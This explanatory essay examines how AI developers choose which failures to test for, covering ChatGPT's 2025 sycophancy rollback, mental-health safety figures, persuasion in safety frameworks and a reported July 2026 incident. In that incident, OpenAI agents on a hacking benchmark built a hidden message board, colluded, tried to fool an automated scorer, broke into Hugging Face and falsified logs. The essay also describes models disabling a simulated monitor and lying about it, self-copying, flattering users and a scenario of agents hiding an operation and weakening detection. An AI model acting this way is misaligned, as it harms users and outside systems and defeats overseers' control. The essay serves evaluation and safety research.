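Testers began measuring hacking ability when models could barely hack. By contrast, chatbots were already flattering people every day when OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, without having a test for flattery.

Researchers call flattery by chatbots sycophancy. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, for instance by praising poor work, agreeing with a false claim or taking their side in a quarrel. This differs from deliberate manipulation of opinion because the model follows the user's view rather than promoting its own. In 2023 a team at Anthropic led by Mrinank Sharma found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. The team traced it partly to a stage of training in which people compare answers and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. The raters sometimes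 preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

Sycophancy was therefore common, known and easy to test for. A team that followed the prevalence rule would have tested for it by 2024.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

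In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, rates them with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to produce more answers that rate highly. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users tend to favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

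Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the model with those of other users, and the group liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it. OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

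Complaints followed immediately. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The A/B test could not have caught this failure, because people like flattery, as Myra Cheng and colleagues showed in experiments published in *Science* in 2026. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up, yet they trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. A trial that measures approval will therefore favour the more sycophantic model, however many people take part.

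A suitable test would have taken little effort. For example, testers could have shown each new version a few hundred bad business plans and counted how often it praised them. Sycophancy resembles the common, quickly reduced failure in the worked example near the start, and the prevalence rule is clearly the better one to follow here.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when the A/B tests look good.

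### Counting rare conversations

Flattery is easy to find because it is so common in chatbots. The worst outcomes associated with it, such as delusions or dependence on a chatbot, are rare. Testers need a very large number of conversations to measure them, and only the chatbot companies have that many. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) says that little is known about how chatbots behave with hundreds of millions of users, apart from a few public reports by OpenAI and Anthropic.

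The most detailed figures are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). Software classified conversations by whether they contained signs of three kinds of trouble. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) reports more than 800 million weekly users, so the 0.15% who showed signs of suicidal intent come to about 1.2 million people.

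| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. One person can also show several kinds of signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

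When conditions are this rare, small errors in the software can greatly distort the estimate of how common they are. Out of a million users, 1,500 might be planning suicide. If the software finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else (both percentages are invented), it flags 1,200 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The estimate would then be 0.22% instead of the true 0.15%. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% of everyone else, the estimate would be 0.32%, more than double the true share. OpenAI warns of this problem and says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases.

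Even a perfect count of suicidal users would not show how much harm the chatbot does, because any popular product will have many of them. In American government surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year. A tester also needs to know how often the model answers these users badly. OpenAI estimated that its October update reduced the rate of unsatisfactory answers in real use by 65 to 80%, but did not publish the rate itself. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

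Deciding which answers are bad is difficult too. Psychiatrists and psychologists who rated the model's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another in 71 to 77% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins.

### What complaints and incident databases miss

Users' complaints reveal failures much faster than this kind of analysis. They exposed the April update within two days, probably because the change was sudden and very obvious. If the change had happened over a year, fewer people would have noticed. Complaints also come from people who recognise that something is wrong, and someone who believes a chatbot that confirms their delusion has no reason to complain. Complaints are therefore likely to overrepresent annoying failures and underrepresent those that deceive or comfort the user.

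Incident databases, such as the OECD monitor described earlier, rely mostly on news reports. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website whose name means roughly "let's remember who did what", logs incidents involving OpenAI and other organisations. Its entry on seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 covers seven people, four of whom had died by suicide, and cites a single Associated Press story. The withdrawn update, which reached hundreds of millions of users, is also one entry, so the number of entries is a poor guide to the number of people harmed.

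But such a database can record severe cases that would be lost in a company's averages, and it can show that a kind of harm exists. The best way to combine the three methods is probably to learn from complaints and incident reports what to look for, then classify conversations to measure how common it is.

### The lawsuits over deaths

Several families hold ChatGPT partly responsible for a relative's suicide. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful death case involving an American teenager and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that the company released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

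Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by December 2026 a judge in San Francisco was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. The families argue that OpenAI's design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, are product defects. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which the strict rules of product liability would not apply.

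Eight American states sued OpenAI separately in October 2026. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent.

These are allegations, and a lawsuit can't show how common a harm is. Inferring chatbots' overall effect from individual deaths is also very hard. According to the World Health Organization, more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, about 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's 800 million users had the same rate as everyone else, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year, some after talking to the chatbot, even if it had no effect.

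The same calculation shows how much harm could go unnoticed. If chatbots raised the rate among these users by 1%, there would be 720 more deaths a year, and neither the courts nor an incident database could distinguish them from the rest. A 1% decrease would prevent about as many deaths, and that would go unnoticed too. Testers who rank failures by present harm would therefore have to rank this one without knowing whether chatbots raise or lower the rate overall. They can still test for answers that clinicians consider dangerous, which are worth preventing either way.

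### The tests OpenAI added

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still working on better tests for conversations with people in distress, according to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or giving advice.

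On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the October version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 97% of its answers, up from 50% for the August version. On conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the share rose from 27% to 92%. But OpenAI wrote the standards, trained the model to follow them and built the software that graded the answers, so some of this improvement may only show that the model had learned the grader's rules. Clinicians found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October version than from GPT-4o. That improvement is smaller, but it was measured against a different model, so the two results are not directly comparable.

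Harm can also build up over a long conversation. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that fixed sets of questions cannot capture this. OpenAI now also has software play a troubled user who responds to whatever the model writes, and grades every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the models it released in August, gives these shares of acceptable replies:

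| Simulated conversations about | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Between June and August, the share of unacceptable replies about self-harm tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. Of the three declines, only this one was statistically significant. These percentages are per reply, so the share of conversations with at least one bad reply is higher. If failures were independent, 49% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one at the June rate, and 88% at the August rate. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both figures lower. The simulated users are designed to provoke failures, so none of these figures describes ordinary use.

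OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in bad answers in a trial with real users, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy. The decision is defensible, since the new model still did better on self-harm than the version in use in May. But it uncomfortably resembles the decision of April 2025, when OpenAI also gave good results from users more weight than a warning. Live trials are weak evidence about rare conversations. At the 2025 rate of 0.05%, a million messages would include only about 500 with signs of suicidal thoughts, and by the rule of three, even 500 good answers would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.6%.

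The August report was also OpenAI's first to include separate tests for users under 18. In September, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of these tests, including emotional reliance and self-harm, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### Sycophancy in 2026

Independent researchers still find sycophancy in every model they test. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares many models by release date and finds no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. All the models gave users more reasons for the users' own view than against it. But even chatbots that the researchers had made especially sycophantic did not polarize participants' choices, so a failure can be universal and still do little damage in most conversations.

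How much sycophancy a developer finds depends on the test. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), older tests in the style of Sharma's found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 comparisons with recent models, so a developer that kept using them would conclude that it had solved the problem. Tests based on personal situations find much more. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models and found large differences, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least sycophantic. Many of the models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work.

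Fixing sycophancy can also make a model too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in conversations of several turns, and an instruction to put accuracy first made all of them less sycophantic but colder towards people who needed sympathy. In conversations with such people, GPT-6 Astra was too cold 0.9% of the time without the instruction and 15.5% with it, and the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. About half of the new failures were severe. Testers therefore need to measure both failures at once, or a developer may replace one with the other.

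### Did worry about catastrophe crowd out these tests?

In 2023, critics warned that talk of future catastrophes would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this view, quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". OpenAI's release process in April 2025 seems to fit the complaint. It had no test for sycophancy, but it did include tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and AI help of that kind had hurt few people or none.

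The best experimental evidence on the general claim comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The paper reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

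Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Throughout, they considered these harms more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, the readers did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of significance after correction for the number of comparisons, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

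This is good evidence against the idea that people can worry about only one kind of risk. But it doesn't show much about how laboratories behave, because a person can be very worried about two dangers at once, while a laboratory has to divide a limited staff between them. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas a company sets its priorities over years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the results don't settle how institutions set agendas and distribute money and expertise.

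Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition had covered, and expected a United Nations panel to deal with the broader concerns. This division of labour is reasonable if the panel does the work. The 2026 report still discusses emotional attachment to chatbots.

For OpenAI, the evidence supports only a weak version of the claim. OpenAI concedes that it reviewed a model's general behaviour less rigorously and formally than the safety risks it already tracked. The tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users. People's idea of what counted as a safety risk may therefore have helped to keep sycophancy off the list of tracked risks.

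But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it lacked staff for a sycophancy test because they were busy testing for biological weapons risks. The two kinds of test need different specialists, and a basic sycophancy test takes little work. OpenAI also overruled a warning from its own testers because users liked the model. The wish to please users explains that decision better than fear of catastrophe does. To settle whether one kind of testing displaces the other, outsiders would need to know how many hours each company spends on each kind and which tests it declined to run.

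### A failure that OpenAI had forecast

Emotional dependence supports the prevalence rule less clearly than sycophancy does, because OpenAI had predicted it. In its August 2024 report on GPT-4o, the company warned that people might develop "emotional reliance" on the model. AllSides' *This is our last day together* (2024) says that OpenAI had seen users form an emotional relationship with the model during testing. OpenAI also noted in the report that a model that remembers details about a user is more appealing but could make people dependent. Eight months later, it found that this memory feature had in some cases made sycophancy worse.

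A team that ranked failures by existing harm in the summer of 2024 might well have put emotional dependence far down its list. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. A team that ranked failures by forecast harm would have had a plausible threat model and a precursor, the attachments seen during testing. It would also have had a reason to start early, since good tests for emotional reliance need clinicians and take longer to build than a set of bad business plans for testing flattery.

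OpenAI started research on emotional reliance but made tests for it a standard part of its releases only in October 2025, 14 months after the warning and six months after it withdrew the update. If six months was enough time to build the tests, OpenAI could have had them by February 2025, two months before the update went out.

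## AI agents that cooperated against instructions at OpenAI in July 2026

Bengio and colleagues trace the concern about losing control of AI systems back to Alan Turing and other founders of computing. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Testers had looked for early signs of it since 2023. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI together broke into another company's systems, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Hardly any published tests had covered that kind of cooperation.

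### What testers had looked for

The best-known test checked whether a model could copy itself. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, let an early version of the model run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The model failed to replicate or gather resources on its own. Later tests split the problem into steps. In AISI's tests, two later models were good at obtaining computing power but uneven at the other steps. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been told were its own files to a new server.

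Researchers also tested models for deception. When told to reach a goal "at all costs", some models switched off a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about it.

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, noting that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. They were probably right about the systems they had studied, but they used only evidence from before December 2025. If the time horizon of leading models kept doubling every 129 days, as METR's figures imply, it more than tripled between December 2025 and July 2026.

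Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, persuasion and self-replication. Cooperation between agents is not one of them, though they say the list is incomplete. Elsewhere they mention that some researchers worry about collusion between agents but describe the evidence as limited.

A few researchers had begun to collect such evidence. In *Colosseum* (2026), several agents divide up work in simulated settings such as a hospital. When the researchers opened a secret channel between two of the agents, it changed what the two did and what they wrote, although nobody had asked them to collude. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) measures whether agents choose to use a secret tool that gives them an unfair advantage in a game.

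Neither test measures whether agents will make their own channel, as the agents at OpenAI did, because in both tests the researchers supplied the secret channel or tool. OpenAI says it is now expanding its evaluations of interactions between agents, so it probably had some before July.

### What the agents did

On 7 July OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark described earlier. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed.

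Some agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. One of these agents found that it could leave messages in a system that other agents also used, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

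The agents soon worked out the answers to their tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had found those answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 700 agents joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The intrusion gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer.

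The agents also organised themselves. The agent that had started the message board handed its notes to one with a larger computing budget, and that agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks. Many wrote that attacking an outside company went beyond their instructions, and a few refused to take part. But of the 533 agents on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

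*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers regard the incident as the first real case of loss of control. It did not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition, because people could still stop the agents once they noticed them. But OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had records from about 1,300 agents, far more than they could read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, although this model had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have been too charitable to the agents. The number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from the message board, but the accounts of why agents acted as they did are less certain.

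### What was foreseen and what was not

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher and one of the three investigators, listed five things she had initially been wrong about. She had not expected so many agents or so much communication between them. She had assumed that they attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. She was surprised by how readily they helped one another to their own detriment, and by how hard they tried to falsify the records of their actions. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the records, apparently trials of a technique.

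Other researchers had forecast some of this. Shevlane and colleagues listed deception as a dangerous capability in 2023. Bengio and colleagues listed evading oversight, and had also reported that models increasingly found loopholes in their tests. AISI's results had indicated for years that models were getting better at hacking. The published tests had mostly missed what happens when agents with all these tendencies can talk to each other. Alone, an agent with an impossible task might have given up or cheated clumsily, but the message board let it use the work of hundreds of others.

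The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but these were not, because the agents cooperated. Suppose that one agent in 20,000 starts a message board and that nearly every agent that finds the board joins in (these numbers are invented). A test of 1,000 agents working separately has about a 5% chance of including one that starts a board. Even then, the testers would see only a single odd, unanswered note. If 20,000 agents run together, the chance that at least one starts a board is 63%, and hundreds of others may then join. A failure too rare to show up when agents are tested separately can therefore be likely in normal use and involve many agents.

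OpenAI could have measured the tendency before July without building a new test, if someone had thought to search its training records. It trains its models to hand work to other agents through an official tool, and it believes that some of them extended this habit to channels of their own. When it later searched the records of one training run behind the research model, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on.

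### The milder events of May and June

Agents had set up a message board before the one in July. On 12 May an agent in a training run was missing a file and left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day, others found such notes and started leaving their own. By 26 May agents were using what they had learned from one another to reach the internet, which OpenAI had blocked. In a separate training run, agents found strangers' login details online and used them to write to Hugging Face. At about this time, a team at OpenAI noticed some of the messages and internet access.

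On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic brought down the system they were using. OpenAI took the system offline, closed the gap that had let agents take control of it, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The repair happened to erase the message board, but agents had a new one within about a day.

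Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) largely concedes this. The people leading the response in July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They treated the outage as a security fault, so they repaired the system but did not change the agents' behaviour.

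The case resembles the version of the earlier worked example in which a safeguard takes two weeks to build and a precursor gives a month's warning, so a team would have time to wait for the precursor. The first note appeared two months before the attack. OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, though it did not run it on these tests.

But the example assumed that the team would recognise the precursor and act on it. If it does so only half the time, waiting loses 25,000 of the 50,000 units that the safeguard saves on average. Building the safeguard first would lose only 1,500, by delaying the work on failure A by two weeks. A team should therefore wait for a warning only if it has decided in advance what would count as one and who has to respond.

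### Cotra's reading and Woodward's

Cotra sees the incident as a major warning and doubts that the next one will be as clear. She wrote that, compared with the known cases of cheating six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a takeover by AI systems. In her scenario, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They then weaken the systems that should detect it and draw in newer models, while companies and governments grow more dependent on AI. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up such an operation by about the end of February 2027.

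Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thought the system had cheated at a task rather than gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

Woodward spoke the day after OpenAI's first disclosure, five weeks before the detailed reports came out. Those reports support him on the motive, since the attack grew out of attempts to pass a test. The agents tried to mislead the scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they also tried to mislead human reviewers. However, the agents did not simply do what they were asked. Their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and many of them recognised that the attack was out of bounds. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker at the time that hacking another company was clearly not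 an acceptable way to finish the task.

Knowing why agents misbehave helps developers choose a remedy. If agents mostly misbehave when a task is impossible, developers can remove such tasks or reward agents for stopping. The motive matters much less for judging the danger, because an agent with no wish to take over could still damage a hospital's network while trying to pass a test. People will also keep setting impossible tasks by mistake, as OpenAI did.

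Cotra's "halfway" is hard to use, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover, and the later steps of her scenario depend on what companies and governments do. Her forecast about the first step is more useful because testers can build a copy of a company's computer system and see whether agents can hide a lasting operation in it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in a test. The most severe alerts reach staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must report and who can stop or restart a test.

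OpenAI also has new tests, including one that measures how often a model attacks outside systems while it works on ExploitGym. It plans to test models for such tendencies throughout their development, including models it will never release, and to search for kinds of misbehaviour that its existing tests don't cover. In training, it is rewarding agents for reporting that a task is broken and teaching them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

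OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to make the monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use misbehaviour that the monitor's designers had not seen.

### Incidents that came to light later

OpenAI also reviewed its older records. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company had notified dozens of outside organisations by late September. In some cases agents had bypassed access controls or used login details that others had left exposed, and in others they had posted unwanted material on websites. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI still describes the July intrusion as the most severe case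 it has found.

ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) covers further disclosures by OpenAI and others. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June. In September OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models, and later that month it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Google, Meta and Anthropic each reported that one of their models had broken into outside organisations during hacking tests. Meta blamed a test setup error that had given its model internet access.

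None of these three companies' cases, as reported, involved agents that secretly cooperated, so they don't show that the problem at OpenAI is common elsewhere. But the public record was incomplete. By the end of June, there had been at least four intrusions that the public did not know about, including the Australian case and three companies that Google's model broke into in May. Anyone who ranked failures by known cases would have counted none of them. When there are no known cases of a failure inside AI companies, it may only mean that the companies have not looked or have not told anyone.

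### What each rule would have recommended in early 2026

A team following the prevalence rule would have ignored cooperation between agents, because no known case had hurt anybody. It might well have worked on cheating in tests, which was common, and doing so would have helped. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

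The team could have removed these tasks, although some might reveal a new level of hacking ability. It would have been better to let agents report a task as impossible and give them credit when they were right. Either change would have taken little work and removed much of the agents' reason to look for help.

A team following the forecast rule would have given loss of control a high priority. But if it had taken its tests from Bengio and colleagues' list of abilities, it would have tested single models for self-replication and deception, and not tested whether several agents would cooperate against instructions. Similarly, British planners prepared for a pandemic but expected influenza.

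A detailed threat model might have served the team better. To work out how an agent could escape from a hacking test, the team would have had to ask which systems the agent could reach from inside and who would notice. The answers lead to stricter isolation and to monitoring of the test itself. Both would have helped against a single agent or hundreds, so the team would not have needed to foresee the cooperation. Such safeguards also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of resilience.

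### Harm from the test itself

Under both rules, a test is a way to learn about harm that happens elsewhere. In July the test itself caused the harm, and the model mainly responsible had no users outside OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues' account of loss of control doesn't quite cover this either, because one of its three conditions is that people deploy a system in a setting where it can do damage.

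Tests of hacking ability are especially prone to such accidents because testers have to draw out the model's full ability. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to see what its models could do. It also allowed some agents far more computation than its products offer, and agents with more computation were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI later found that the instructions and control software it uses in ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. A test that included them would be safer, but it would no longer show what the model can do without them. Monitoring and isolation can make a test safer without making the model less able to solve its tasks.

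Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that the test was a normal one, of a kind companies had run for years, but that models had become capable enough for a failed test to spill over into real systems. Building an evaluation is still preparation, as with the vaccines discussed earlier, but running one on a capable agent can put outsiders at risk, as collecting wild viruses can.

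When a test requires safeguards, work on them has to be scheduled from the test date rather than the release date. Suppose a developer plans to test a model for hacking in March and release it in June, and reliable isolation takes nine months to build. The developer must start building it the previous June to have it ready for the test. Counting back from the release would put the start in September, three months too late.

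## Persuasion, a risk that is on some test lists and off others

Before July 2026, OpenAI had not committed to track cooperation between agents as a danger in its safety framework. It had committed to track persuasion, but removed that risk from the framework in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a version of the same risk to its own framework. Both companies could read the same research, so the difference must come largely from how they decide which risks to list.

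### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

In February 2019, OpenAI for the first time held back a model because it feared disinformation. The model, GPT-2, could continue any text a user typed, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. The company released a small version first, then three larger ones over the next nine months, while it and outside researchers looked for misuse. It had found no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full model in November.

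The delay did little harm but probably achieved little too. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the next largest version's 6.72. By August, two graduate students had also built their own copy. The forecast that fluent fake text would become cheap to produce was right but early. The weaker part of the threat model was the assumption that propagandists were short of text, when they mostly lack readers. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its models, and that none seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them.

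In 2024, more than 60 countries held national elections. In a World Economic Forum survey published that January, experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk over the next two years. Some AI fakes appeared, including a phone message that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. But Britain's Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during the British, French and European elections, and no evidence that they changed a result. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 political deepfakes from around the world and judged that half were not meant to deceive anyone.

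This is good evidence that fakes did not overwhelm the elections. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots, because private conversations leave no viral posts for researchers to count. A team that ranked failures by the harm seen so far would still have ranked persuasion low at the start of 2025.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy. In 2024 GPT-4o slightly exceeded the "medium" threshold for persuasive text. A "high" score would have blocked a release until safeguards brought the risk down.

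The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can describe how AI would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
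- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

Three areas passed: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI sets thresholds for each risk on the list and promises not to release a model that crosses one without adequate safeguards. It was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its model Astra. For models at that level, the 2025 text calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards.

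OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they failed. It argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, and said it would rely on investigating influence operations and on its ban on using its products for political campaigning. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company "appears to be shifting its approach".

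The framework also has a second list, called "research categories", for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria. OpenAI promises to work on threat models and tests for them, and may later move them to the main list. The five categories are long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance in tests, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons there from the main list, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. It left persuasion off both lists, though it could have made it a research category, as a risk it did not yet know how to assess.

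### Manipulation on other lists

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025. A company representative told Axios that it had developed new tests for the threshold (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The April 2026 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold but marks it "exploratory". A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result.

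Google DeepMind recognises that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, and uses this as a reason not to demand very costly protection against theft of the model. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, the same slowness can be a reason to leave a risk off the list.

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those with the most capable models must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

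At the end of that year, manipulation was still rare on company lists. Of the twelve developers covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), only Google DeepMind and Nvidia listed it. Then the law began to have an effect. Microsoft explains in the change log of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) that it added harmful manipulation and loss of control after the EU finished its Code and California and New York passed their laws. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes, also called the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers manipulation too. OpenAI still bases its own decisions on its older framework.

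The Code, as quoted by METR, calls for measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has set a threshold for manipulation. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for this risk. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

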